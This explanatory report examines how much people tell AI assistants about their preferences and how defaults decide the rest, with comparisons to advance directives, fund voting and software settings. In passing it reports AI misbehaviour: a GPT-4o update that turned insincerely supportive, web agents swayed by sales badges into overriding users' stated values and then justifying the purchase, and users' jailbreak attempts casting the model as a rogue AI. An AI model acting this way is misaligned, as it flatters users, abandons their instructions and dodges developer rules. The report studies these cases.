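# How much people will tell a personal AI assistant about their preferences, and what decides the rest

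## What an assistant can be told, and how

A personal AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary written or spoken language. Its developer trains a large language model on large amounts of text and then tunes it to suit people in general. Fitting it to one person takes more information, much of which only that person has. Preference specification is a user deliberately telling the assistant how to behave or what to favour. Some users do this a lot and others never do, but the assistant has to act in both cases.

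The request "book me a weekend away" gives a length of stay and little else. It sets no budget or standard of comfort. It leaves open whether the user minds flying for two nights, whether the assistant may search their email for a free weekend or give their phone number to a hotel, and whether it should pay for a non-refundable room without asking first.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed nine travel agents and eight travellers, and had the travellers try planning a trip with Gemini and Tripadvisor. The AI tools often rushed to an itinerary and responded only to needs that the traveller had spelled out, while the human agents probed for preferences and picked up on ambiguities. Those sessions used early tools, in summer 2024, but later AI agents still have this weakness. *TREK* (2026), a test of 15 AI agents on complex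 trips, found that unstated needs were among the top two causes of failure for every agent. For instance, an agent booked a hotel that doesn't take pets for someone travelling with pets. The most capable agent had few problems left on the other measures, yet it fell short of full marks in 54% of the tasks that involved unstated needs, even though it had a description of the traveller to work from.

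The user may not have decided some of what the request leaves out. Sun and colleagues draw on a long line of research in which people form their preferences while they plan, as they see what is on offer and what it costs, so they don't start with a complete list of wishes.

A default is what the assistant does, or which setting applies, when the user says nothing. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, studied the defaults of agents that operate websites. They built replicas of six sites for shopping, travel, dining and housing, set 14 tasks on them, and ran four agents both with and without a stated value or preference. Without one, the agents took the shortest path through the site and leaned towards frugality and conformity. On that evidence, an agent told only to "book me a weekend away" would choose something cheap and popular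 that it found quickly.

A designer can also replace the default with an active choice, in which the user must pick an option before going on. For example, the assistant might not start booking until the user has selected either "ask me before paying" or "pay up to a limit". This guarantees an answer, but it places an elicitation burden on every user, which is the time, thought and disclosure that stating preferences requires. Naming a budget takes seconds. Deciding how much a quieter room is worth takes thought, and asking for a hotel with a lift because of a bad hip discloses a health problem.

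### Style, task and value

Style preferences are about how the assistant communicates, such as the length and warmth of its replies. Task preferences are about the result of a particular job, such as which hotel or train to book. Value preferences are about whose interests count, which risks are acceptable and how the assistant should treat contested questions. For the weekend away, "keep it short" is a style preference, "by the sea, under €300" is a task preference, and "no flights" and "don't spend my money without asking" are value preferences.

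Researchers classify preferences in different ways. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of assistants' memory, separates preferences about how an assistant communicates and acts from preferences about the content it produces. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes behavioural preferences, on how users communicate and reason, from topical ones, on what they prioritise in a given context. Neither has a separate category for values. Gebreegziabher and colleagues do, treating values as relatively stable principles about what is desirable and preferences as the choices people make in a given situation when they pursue those values. In their experiment, a value might be universalism, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values, while a preference was for a specific action on the page, such as choosing vegan options. Both kinds of wording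 changed what the agents did, but value wording leaves more to interpretation, because a user who cares about sustainability might want the train, a destination closer to home, or no trip at all.

In real speech, the kinds of preference overlap. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) includes a sample user who wants an AI that stays professional, skips the small talk and does not "try to steer what I think". The first two wishes are about style and the last is about values. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that someone who likes answers that admit uncertainty may be expressing a value, such as humility about what anyone can know, as well as a taste in prose. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) gives the example "Always ask before purchases over $50". This is a value preference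 worded as a task instruction, because it sets how much risk of an unwanted purchase the user will accept.

The distinction matters because a user notices the wrong style in the first reply and can correct it, but may not discover that the assistant has misjudged their values until the money is spent. They may never discover it if they don't learn which options the assistant left out.

### The channels, from most effort to least

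The request itself is the most flexible channel and, over time, the most laborious. A user can state all three kinds of preference in one prompt: a tone, a price ceiling and a refusal to fly. The request also tends to override anything the user said earlier. In *Offscript*, Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025) tested how well GPT-5 Chat kept to standing instructions and found that it consistently gave priority to the latest message. When an instruction called for brevity and an automated tester then requested three paragraphs, the model wrote three paragraphs. But a preference stated in a prompt may not carry over to the next conversation, so the user may have to repeat it.

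Custom instructions let users write their preferences once instead of repeating them, because the assistant reads the instructions before every conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the free and cheapest paid plans, and 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, on the others. Claude also has account-wide instructions, and Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes others that apply only within one project, so a user can keep travel preferences separate from work preferences.

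Such a text can state any kind of preference, but the assistant may not follow it. Clark and colleagues tested 65 instructions about information seeking that people had shared on Reddit. Some dealt with presentation, while others told the model when to express uncertainty or decline to answer, which comes close to a value preference. A second model tried to get GPT-5 Chat to break the instructions and flagged at least one violation for about 85% of them. Two human reviewers both confirmed a violation in only 22.2% of the flagged conversations, and they often disagreed. Because the testing model sometimes asked outright for what an instruction forbade, and was always trying to cause a violation, these figures are weak evidence of how often instructions fail in ordinary use. Elaborate instructions that switch between several modes did fail frequently.

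When an assistant asks a clarifying question, it raises the subject and the user only has to reply. In ChatGPT's shopping research, which OpenAI launched in November 2025, the user describes a purchase, ChatGPT asks about it, and the user's reactions to products then guide the search. A question can draw out any kind of preference, but only on the subject it raises. Someone who has just answered questions about flight dates and price will probably not volunteer a view on aviation emissions. Companies also have reasons to limit questions. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.5 Instant, its default model from May 2026, partly by saying that it asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions.

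Choosing between sample responses requires even less of users, because they don't have to put the preference into words. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) studies travel-planning agents that can revise the user's conditions on their own, ask a question, or show one or two itineraries and invite feedback. The travellers are simulated, and their feedback may name one aspect of an itinerary without giving figures. A real person's choice between samples can convey even less. The method suits style and task preferences, since people may recognise the right hotel before they can describe it. It conveys values poorly, because a user who picks the train itinerary may care about the climate, be afraid of flying, or have noticed that it was cheaper.

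Presets and sliders take a minute to set in a settings menu. For ChatGPT, OpenAI offers a default personality and six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. They change the assistant's tone but not its abilities or safety rules. When the company released GPT-5.1, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo explained in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that it offers several because "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs". On 19 December 2025 the company added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Each is a menu with the options More, Default and Less, so they are sliders only in a loose sense. OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, lists the same four controls, all of which concern style. Claude's "styles" have the same scope, and Anthropic lets users build their own from a writing sample or a description.

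Settings that cover more than style have since appeared elsewhere in the menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record a control added in June 2026 for connected apps such as email and calendars. The user chooses whether ChatGPT always asks before using them, asks before making changes, or asks only before important changes. This preset expresses a value preference about how much the assistant may risk on the user's behalf. Its default is "Allow low-risk actions". In September OpenAI extended that default to new connections with health data, and noted that more than 70% of the people using the health feature had already chosen to let ChatGPT use such data without asking each time. A slider added in August sets how much thought the model puts into an answer. The final step of the weekend away has no setting, because ChatGPT's agent for longer tasks always asks for confirmation before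 it completes a reservation or a payment. Between November 2025 and the end of October 2026 the notes announce no menu for whose interests should count or how to handle contested questions, so a user with views on those has to write them down.

Users can rate a reply with one tap, usually on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath it, but the rating doesn't show which preference prompted it. A thumbs down on a suggested hotel could mean that the room was too expensive, that the answer was too long, or that the user objects to the owner. ChatGPT has allowed more specific feedback since May 2026. Users can see which stored facts shaped a reply and mark one as not relevant.

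An assistant's memory, the facts and inferences it carries from one conversation to the next, builds up without effort from the user. ChatGPT began updating its memories automatically in June 2026. Claude's memory reached all users in March 2026, according to Glennon's Syracuse University guide, *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*; it extracts details such as the user's role and preferred formatting after each chat. Google switched on Gemini's use of past chats by default, 9to5Google (2025) reported. Users choose whether to connect Gmail, photos or search history, but once they opt in, Gemini draws on the connected apps in every new chat unless they turn that off. In principle, memory can hold all three kinds of preference, although what it holds about values may be a guess from behaviour. Users still have to check what is stored, because ChatGPT's memory summary, for example, can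 contain mistakes that someone who never reads it will miss.

### Developer, business and user

The user is one of three parties whose instructions shape a reply. The developer is the company that trains the model, and its rules come first. Some developers publish these rules in a developer specification, which states how the model should behave and what users may change. The business that deploys the model in a product, such as an airline with a booking assistant, comes second. It writes a system message, a standing text that the model reads before the user's first message and that the user usually never sees. OpenAI tells businesses that build on its models to use the system message for an effect similar to custom instructions. The user comes third and can adjust what the other two have left open.

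The order of priority becomes visible when instructions conflict. In some of the texts that Clark and colleagues collected, users tried to override the developer's instructions by telling the model that it was a rogue AI without guardrails. Conflicts with a business's instructions are harder for a user to spot. If a hotel chain's system message restricts recommendations to the chain's own hotels, a guest who asks its assistant for the best place in town will hear only about those hotels, and may not know that others were excluded. Employers can also sit between the developer and the user, since the administrators of a company's ChatGPT workspace decide which features its staff can use.

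Websites have no place in this order, but they can lead an agent to ignore a preference that the user stated clearly and through a channel able to convey it. In six of their 14 tasks, Gebreegziabher and colleagues added badges for discounts, best sellers and popular choices. These badges frequently overrode the value or preference in the agent's instructions, and the agent then produced a justification for the purchase.

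### Effect size and meta-analysis

How strongly a default or a longer list of options moves people is a question of degree, and experimenters report the answer as an effect size. The common measure, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If people who chose from a short list of hotels rate their satisfaction at 7 on average, those who chose from a long list rate theirs at 6, and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.5. A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones, and estimates how much the true effects differ between studies. An average near zero can mean that there is no effect in any study, or that strong effects in opposite directions cancel out.

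## How many users of AI assistants state their preferences

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published how many users have written custom instructions or switched presets. The available estimates come from a survey, usage figures that companies released for other reasons, and instruction files that programmers have made public. The estimates range from about one message in a thousand to two thirds of popular software projects, largely because they count different things.

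### A survey estimate

The most direct estimate comes from recruitment for *I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a study of why people customise chatbots. To find participants, the researchers asked 1,071 people in the US and UK whether they had personalised "an AI companion in a more permanent way (beyond one-off prompts)". The question gave custom instructions and self-made characters as examples, and was asked on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer research questionnaires. Of those asked, 213 (20%) said yes. After reading their answers, the researchers concluded that 16 of them had misunderstood customisation and that another 28 had probably used an AI to write their replies. Without the 16, the share is 18%, and without either group it is 16%.

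The true share among users could well be lower. Everyone in the sample had reported experience with chatbots of this kind and had a perfect approval record on Prolific, so these were experienced computer users. Those who said yes were paid £2.25 for a further questionnaire, while the others received 10p, so anyone who guessed how the screening worked had a reason to say yes.

But the wording could also have made the figure too low. Someone who has told ChatGPT to skip the pleasantries in work emails may not think of it as an "AI companion", and the researchers screened out people who answered "maybe" or "not sure". These biases matter more than sampling error, which would move the figure by only two or three percentage points either way. The question also covers anything a person has ever set up, including instructions they have since forgotten.

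Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, came close to a better measurement. They asked 400 ChatGPT users to open the custom instructions tab and copy out what it contained. But the questionnaire first invited people with an empty tab to fill it in, so the answers mix instructions people already had with ones they wrote during the survey. The paper is about how chatbots' answers differ from person to person, and it doesn't report what share of users had instructions. The data are public, but a count based on them would include both kinds of instructions.

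### Settings that few people change

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, had to select one themselves. GPT-5 then introduced a router that chose for them. Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted these figures on his blog as a sign of how few people had used the old menu to switch to a better model.

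That seems right about the menu, although a daily count misses people who choose a reasoning model once a week. It is weaker evidence about preferences in general, because the menu controlled the quality and speed of an answer, and someone who never opened it may still have firm views on flying or privacy. The rise is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI replaced its main model and withdrew older ones at the same time, and the launch probably made people curious. Most importantly, the later figures include cases where the router chose the model, so they don't show that the additional users had already wanted a reasoning model but hadn't asked for one.

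OpenAI's next move casts some doubt on that reading. On 11 December 2025 it stopped the automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to its low-cost Go plan, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. According to The Decoder, the company said these users preferred the standard chat experience. If so, many of those who never used the menu were content with the quick model. But reasoning models are expensive to run, and if cost was the main reason, the reversal is weak evidence of what users wanted. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI gave its newer slider for the amount of thought only to paying users, so some users can't state this preference at all.

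A second figure, on personality, comes from OpenAI's announcement that it would retire GPT-4o, a model that some users loved for its warmth. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This understates the demand, because the percentage counts many users who could not choose the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and, after protests, restored it for paying subscribers. Altman concluded from the protests that ChatGPT needed "more per-user customization of model personality", as quoted by 9to5Mac. OpenAI has since added the presets and the warmth control but has published no figures on their use.

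People may also leave a setting alone because they have never seen it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which ten people completed tasks with a chatbot. None of them looked for the built-in controls that turn off memory or keep chats out of model training. When the researchers added a panel that displayed these controls, eight people explored them and five used at least one. Ten people are too few to estimate a rate, but the same participants would have seemed indifferent to privacy without the panel and concerned about it with the panel. Visibility may also explain why most users of ChatGPT's health feature had already chosen a permission setting, since people who connect their health data have probably seen it.

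Users can also state a lasting preference by telling ChatGPT to remember it. In the logs analyzed in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates followed such a command, and ChatGPT made the rest without one.

### How often users rate a reply

People rarely give a thumbs-up, even though it takes only one tap. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google provides to its own developers. The 372 developers in the sample, all of whom had used the assistant more than ten times, rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%) and left a rating in 2% of their conversations.

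Meta reports that about 0.1% of its chatbot's messages receive a "Love" reaction (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The reaction requires a long press and can only express approval, so it is probably rarer than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. It is also more common in certain kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and bonding with the AI, where people often use it to say goodbye.

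OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the share of ChatGPT or Claude replies that users rate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations, gives the number of ratings each month and how many were positive. It warns that raters are self-selected and may respond mainly to very good or very bad replies. Microsoft's researchers had the same worry in *Working with AI* (2025). They had 100,000 rated Copilot conversations but did most of their analysis on a separate random sample.

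Developers who don't rate a reply may still react to it in their next message. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of these messages, and it classed about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive. Together, these reactions were more than 13 times as common as thumbs ratings. The classifier agreed with human readers on three quarters of the messages they checked, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is large enough to remain even with many classification errors. Complaining in the next message takes little extra effort because the user has to write that message anyway, whereas a rating interrupts the work and doesn't fix the answer.

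The few ratings that people give can shape the default model for those who never rate a reply. Han and colleagues trained a model partly to attract Love reactions, and in a live test it received 28% more of them. Its tone became bubblier, and a model given too much of this training began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!" OpenAI also uses thumbs ratings in training. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in an update that made the model insincerely supportive.

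### Instruction files in software projects

Programmers state far more preferences. Coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision, start each session by reading a text file in the project's folder, commonly named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The file does for a project what custom instructions do for a person. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) looked for such files in 1,000 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found at least one in 66.2% of the more popular projects and 50.2% of the less popular ones.

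The sample contains only projects in which agents had already proposed changes to the code, and it counts projects rather than people, so these percentages don't mean that programmers are three times as willing as other people to describe their wishes. A project with dozens of contributors counts even if only one of them wrote a file, and the typical file has a single author. Programmers still have good reasons to make the effort. They write configuration files as part of the job, the whole team benefits from the file at every session, and a failed test soon exposes a missing instruction.

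Many of them then leave the file alone. Among 448 files whose history Shanto and colleagues could follow, 40.4% had only one recorded edit, and the median was two. For the file that GitHub's Copilot reads, 48.2% of edits came within two weeks of an agent's proposal that had failed or needed heavy review. Shanto and colleagues caution that this timing doesn't establish a motive, but it would make sense for people to write a preference down once an agent has got it wrong. Similarly, about 70% of the ordinary users in Skjuve and colleagues' final sample of 169 reported changing their set-up after first finishing it, because they weren't happy with the result.

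Using more than one assistant adds to the work. Of the popular projects with instruction files, 42.2% kept them in more than one format. Of the 386 pairs of matching sections the researchers compared, 16.1% gave guidance that would lead two agents to behave differently. In Dawarich, an app for tracking location history, one file has agents check the layout of code with Prettier, and the other requires a rival tool, Biome.

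### What the instructions ask for

The table gives the share of files with at least one section on each subject. The last column averages AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and the formats for two other coding tools, Copilot and Cursor.

| Subject | AGENTS.md | CLAUDE.md | Average of four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things to do and not to do | 80.1% | 69.8% | 81.2% |
| Building, running and installing | 87.1% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
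| Structure of the project | 77.5% | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| Tests | 79.5% | 62.1% | 59.1% |
| Code style and formatting | 51.9% | 49.0% | 52.6% |
| Performance requirements | 32.7% | 39.2% | 33.6% |
| Security and secrets | 36.3% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| Ownership and contacts | 25.6% | 17.9% | 18.8% |

Most of this is information about the project or a task preference, such as which command runs the tests. About half the files cover code style. Shanto and colleagues took their categories from *Agent READMEs* (2025), an earlier study of 2,303 files, and none of the categories is for values. A rule about which risks the agent may take could be counted under "do and don't" along with purely technical bans, so the table doesn't show what percentage of files state value preferences. Security, the subject closest to a value preference, appears in about three files in ten.

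Personal agents have files meant more explicitly for values. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists core truths, personality traits and safety boundaries as the contents of SOUL.md, a file kept by the open-source agent OpenClaw. The agent's name and avatar go in another file, IDENTITY.md. Nobody appears to have counted what owners write in these files. Owners don't need to be programmers. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, and six of them had no programming experience when they started.

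For ordinary chatbots, the best evidence on content is what Skjuve and colleagues' 169 participants gave as their reasons for customising. Most gave several, and the researchers advise caution with the percentages, which come from sorting free-text answers into themes:

- 83% wanted more useful practical help, often meaning clearer language, shorter answers and less repeated prompting.
- 40% wanted emotional support or company.
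- 24% wanted answers they could trust, for instance from an assistant that admits when it doesn't know.
- 19% wanted it to disagree with them or hold them to their goals.
- 14% wanted to adjust how human it seemed, in either direction.
- 14% wanted more creativity or fun.
- 10% wanted an extension of themselves, with their own style, priorities and values.

Most of the preferences on this list are about style or tasks. Wanting honest doubt or disagreement is close to a value preference, because it concerns how truthful the assistant should be when the user would rather hear something else. Most explicit mentions of values came from the smallest group. One participant in that group described an AI with "motherly instincts" that was family-oriented and interested in sustainability. None of the seven themes is about the interests of anyone other than the user.

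Clark and colleagues started with 115 custom instructions that people had shared on Reddit. Before their test, they set aside 50 that had nothing to do with finding information, mostly requests for role-play or attempts to get round safety rules. People who post their instructions have probably put unusual effort into them, so this collection is a poor guide to what a typical user writes.

### What the effort buys

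Whether stating a preference is worth the trouble depends on whether the assistant acts on it. In Clark and colleagues' December 2025 test of GPT-5 Chat, one human reviewer saw a violation in 39% of the flagged conversations and the other in 31%. At least one of them saw a violation in 48.1%, but they agreed on one in only about a fifth. Unclear instructions may be part of the difficulty, since two experts could disagree about whether the model had obeyed. Some failures were clear, such as when a user asked for short answers to questions in parentheses and full answers to the rest, and the model sometimes gave full answers to both.

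Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested whether models still apply a preference revealed far back in a long history. They invented 100 users with ten preferences each and generated conversations in which the user revealed these in one of four ways, from a direct statement to scattered remarks about experiences over several sessions. Each user also had three preferences that never came up, which a model could only infer from the other ten. They then added unrelated chat, bringing the history to as many as 247,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and asked a question to which a preference applied. Another model scored the answers for awareness of the preference, fit with it and general quality.

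Scores fell as the history grew longer and as the wording became less direct. They fell further when the unrelated chat came after the preference, even at the same total length. The models also did worse on preferences they had to infer, as when someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics asks about cleaning products. GPT-5 and its smaller version used preferences much more actively than the other models, but they also declined the most as conditions got harder. The users were synthetic, and stronger models have appeared since, so current assistants may do better. The preferences also had to be "value-free", so this mainly tested tastes.

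Stating a preference plainly does seem to work better than hinting at it. One of the simplest remedies was to add a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's earlier preferences. For the two GPT-5 models, at 142,000 tokens, this worked about as well as giving worked examples or retrieving the most relevant earlier messages, although retrieval did better in the longest histories. But a user who has to add that sentence is repeating themselves again, which custom instructions should make unnecessary.

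Writing more doesn't reliably help either. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites a study from ETH Zurich in which instruction files tended to lower coding agents' success on Python tasks and raise the cost of running them by over 20%. That study didn't isolate which features of the files caused these effects. Having a model draft the file saves effort but can lose detail. When Shanto and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, write instruction files using similar files as a guide, 19.4% of the 278 sections they checked kept everything the developers had asked for and 61.2% kept part of it.

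An assistant can also follow a preference too strictly. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports that stored preferences can lead models to leave out information a user needs for a decision, and a user who asked for short answers can't easily notice what is missing.

People who customise their assistants are mostly pleased with the result. In Skjuve and colleagues' sample, 79% described better practical support, though people who tried customising and gave up are less likely to have joined such a study. Some participants failed to get what they wanted. One tried to stop a model from agreeing with everything and found it "quite resistant to my instructions".

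Wang and colleagues have firmer evidence that an account's contents change the answers. When asked for companies the user might like, a model with no user information recommended Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in real people's accounts. However, the comparison does not separate the effects of custom instructions, memory and other differences between the two settings, and more varied answers do not necessarily suit users better.

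How a limit on an agent's actions is enforced matters more than its wording. Feng and colleagues inspected the code of twelve open-source projects for personal agents and companions, and concluded that whether a limit holds depends on whether it is enforced by the program or only written in a prompt. The people they interviewed had often added enforced limits only after something went wrong. Someone who wants an assistant always to ask before paying is therefore safer with a permission setting, if the developer has built one, than with a sentence in their custom instructions.

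## How often people state their wishes in other fields

AI assistants are too new for there to be long records of who instructs them, but people can also state their wishes in other fields. For decades they have been able to write down what medical treatment they want and change how their software behaves. More recently, some investors have been able to influence how their funds vote at company meetings. In each case, a default applies to anyone who gives no instruction.

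### Medical care

An advance directive takes effect when a person can no longer make medical decisions. It may be a living will, which describes the treatment the person wants or refuses, or a power of attorney, which names someone to decide for them. Yadav, Gabler and colleagues (2017), in *Approximately one in three US adults completes any type of advance directive*, combined 150 studies covering 795,909 people and found that 36.7% had a directive of some kind. According to Penn Medicine's *Two out of three US adults have not completed an advance directive*, 29.3% had a living will and 33.4% had named a decision-maker.

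The rate has not obviously risen since. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 8,750 US adults in September 2025, and 31% said they had a living will or advance directive. Rates can be much lower elsewhere. *Determinants of advance-directive completion for end-of-life preparedness among older Korean adults* reports a rate of 11.1%, ranging from 7.7% among those with no formal education to 20.9% among those who went to college.

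Chronically ill patients were only slightly more likely than healthy adults to have an advance directive in Yadav and colleagues' review (38.2% compared with 32.7%). Age matters more. Pew Research Center found that 64% of people in their seventies had one. Older people have more reason to write a directive, but they have also had more time to do so, and a directive stays in force for years.

Few people seem to object to completing an advance directive. *Which online format is most effective for assisting Baby Boomers* describes a trial that encouraged people to complete one through email prompts or an online course. The most common reasons for not finishing were being too busy (26%) and feeling that it was not the right time (21%), and only 1% had no interest. People who join such a trial are probably keener than most, and they have certainly heard of directives. In the US and Dutch surveys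 cited in *Prevalence, Perception, and Predictors of Advance Directives among Hong Kong Chinese*, the most common reason people gave for not having a directive was lack of awareness.

Katherine Courtright, the senior author of the US review, told WRVO (2017) that many people don't sign the document because they worry that refusing resuscitation will mean getting no care at all.

Explaining advance directives to people may not be enough to get them to complete one. *Increasing the completion rate of the advance directives in primary care setting* reports a randomised trial with 158 participants. In the control group, 29.4% had completed a directive or planned to, compared with 36.4% and 30.8% in the two groups that received extra help. The differences were not statistically significant, but each group had just over 50 people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

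### Votes in investment funds

An index fund often holds shares in hundreds of companies on behalf of its investors. Those shares carry votes on matters such as directors and executive pay, and by default the fund's manager decides how to cast them. In 2022 BlackRock began letting some investors choose a voting policy instead, and Vanguard did the same in 2023. Vanguard offers five policies, including one that follows the company board's recommendations and one that gives weight to environmental and social issues.

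In September 2026, Vanguard (2026) announced that participation had risen more than sixfold in a year, from 82,000 investors to 507,000. But the number of eligible investors had grown almost as fast, from 4 million in March 2025 (Vanguard, 2025) to 22 million in February 2026 (Vanguard, 2026). Dividing participants by eligible investors gives a participation rate of 1.7% in 2023, about 2% in 2024 and 2025, and 2.3% in 2026. Most of the 22 million had been eligible for a year or less, so the rate may still rise.

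Far more investors say they are interested. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 55% of 914 investors expressed strong interest in such programmes in an Ipsos survey conducted for Vanguard in mid-2026. That figure may be inflated, because saying yes to a survey takes little effort and Vanguard has an interest in showing demand, but even a much lower figure would be well above 2%.

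The usual explanation for why small investors don't vote is "rational apathy". Working out how to vote takes effort, and one small investor's vote almost never changes the result. Kerber (2025), in *Lazy investors unite! Vanguard confronts the 'rational apathy' challenge*, estimates that an investor in a fund of 500 companies would face about 4,500 decisions a year. Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2021) found the expected pattern in US records of how individuals vote the shares they own directly. Turnout rose with the size of the holding and the expected benefit of winning, and fell when voting took more effort.

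A menu of policies reduces the 4,500 decisions to one, yet about 98% of Vanguard's eligible investors haven't made it. Many probably don't know they can. An executive at Broadridge, which runs the voting technology, says in Governance Intelligence's *How pass-through voting is rewriting the rules of corporate influence* (2026) that individual investors need "more education and more outreach". Convenience may matter too. In 2025, investors with Vanguard accounts could choose a policy inside the account, and those who did held 9% of the eligible assets there, compared with about 3.4% across the whole programme. However, people who open an account directly with Vanguard may also be more interested in how it votes.

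Large institutions take part more. BlackRock reports that clients with $923 billion of the $3.96 trillion in eligible assets, or 23%, were using its programme in June 2026. Vanguard's 2.3% is a share of people, but its share of money was still only about 4%. BlackRock's programme began with institutions such as pension funds, which have larger holdings and often employ staff to think about votes. For *The Emergence of Pass-Through Voting and its Implications for Shareholder Stewardship*, Gomtsian and Gosling (2026) interviewed 46 executives at 33 organisations in the UK market about their motives. Institutions that had adopted voting choice, or were considering it, often wanted consistent votes across money held with several managers. They also wanted votes to match their beliefs when they couldn't find a manager who shared them.

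BlackRock describes leaving the vote to its own team as "itself a choice and a deliberate decision by the client". That is true of some clients, but the figures don't distinguish them from clients who never considered the matter. Vanguard lets investors actively select the policy that would have applied anyway, so it can identify some who chose the default deliberately. In 2026 that option accounted for 28% of the assets for which investors made a choice. Some people are therefore content with the default and will say so, but their number is weak evidence about everyone who stayed silent.

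Investors who choose how their shares are voted may also want different things from those who don't. Kerber reports that Tesla shareholders narrowly approved two proposals in 2024 that Vanguard's own team supported. Investors in Vanguard's choice programme abstained or sided with management on 36% of the programme's shares. Researchers calculated that both proposals would have failed if all of Vanguard's index funds had voted the same way. Gomtsian and Gosling note that in November 2025 White House officials were considering a rule that would make index funds copy the votes of investors who do choose. At Vanguard's current participation rate, about one investor in 43 would then decide for the rest.

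### Software settings

*Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011) reports the best-known figure on software settings. In the early days of personal computers, Spool's team asked people to email in the file where Microsoft Word stored its settings, and several hundred did. Fewer than 5% had changed any of the 150 or more settings. Automatic saving was off by default because a programmer had filled the file with zeros, which meant "off", while waiting for someone to supply the real defaults. The users the team interviewed had assumed that Microsoft had a good reason for leaving it off.

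Spool gives no exact sample size, date or version of Word. He also says that programmers and designers almost always changed their settings, so the sample could not have included many of them. The finding has also changed in retelling. Pixel Envy's *Why Default Settings Should Be Right* quotes a Guardian article that attributes the research to Microsoft.

Page, Johnsgard and colleagues (1996), in *User Customization of a Word Processor*, found nearly the opposite. They recruited 101 registered users of WordPerfect, a rival program, without telling them the study was about customisation. After 28 days they compared each person's configuration files with the defaults and found that 92% had customised something, with an average of 9.1 changes each.

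Much depends on what counts as customising:

| What the participants did | Share |
|---|---|
| Any form of customisation | 92% |
| Changed a general preference, such as the time between backups | 86% |
| Changed the bar of buttons for common commands | 77% |
| Used a macro, which replays a series of actions | 63% |
| Changed the appearance of the buttons | 17% |
| Changed the menus | 4% |

Macros count as customisation even if they came with the program. A researcher who looked only at menus on the same disks would have concluded that almost nobody customises.

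A much larger study also defined customisation differently from Page and colleagues. Microsoft's *Let's Talk About Customization* reports on about a hundred million users of Office 2003. Fewer than 2% of sessions had customised toolbars or menus, and most of those involved four or fewer commands. This figure excludes general preferences, the most common kind of change in the WordPerfect study, and is a share of sessions, whereas Page and colleagues counted people.

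But the definition can't explain the whole gap. Spool counted any changed setting, which is close to the "general preference" row, where Page and colleagues found 86%. The Office figure covers adding, removing and moving buttons, which most of the WordPerfect users had done. Counting sessions should have raised the Office figure, because heavy users contribute more sessions, and in the WordPerfect study heavy users customised the most. Differences between the products and samples must therefore also matter. WordPerfect's button bar was easy to change, and people who register their software and agree to a month-long study are probably more engaged than the average Office user.

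Page and colleagues could link only one characteristic, amount of use, to customisation. Job title made no significant difference, but the study had little chance of detecting one because its sample included only about ten programmers.

In *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software*, Mackay (1991) studied why people bother to customise software. Over four months she interviewed 51 staff of a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, from secretaries to systems programmers, and examined their customisation files. The most common triggers were noticing that they kept repeating the same actions (43%), wanting the software to behave as it had before an upgrade (43%), and finding something too annoying to tolerate (41%). Seeing a colleague do something they liked prompted 39%. All the interviewees had borrowed customisation files from other people, which saves time and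 lowers the risk of breaking something.

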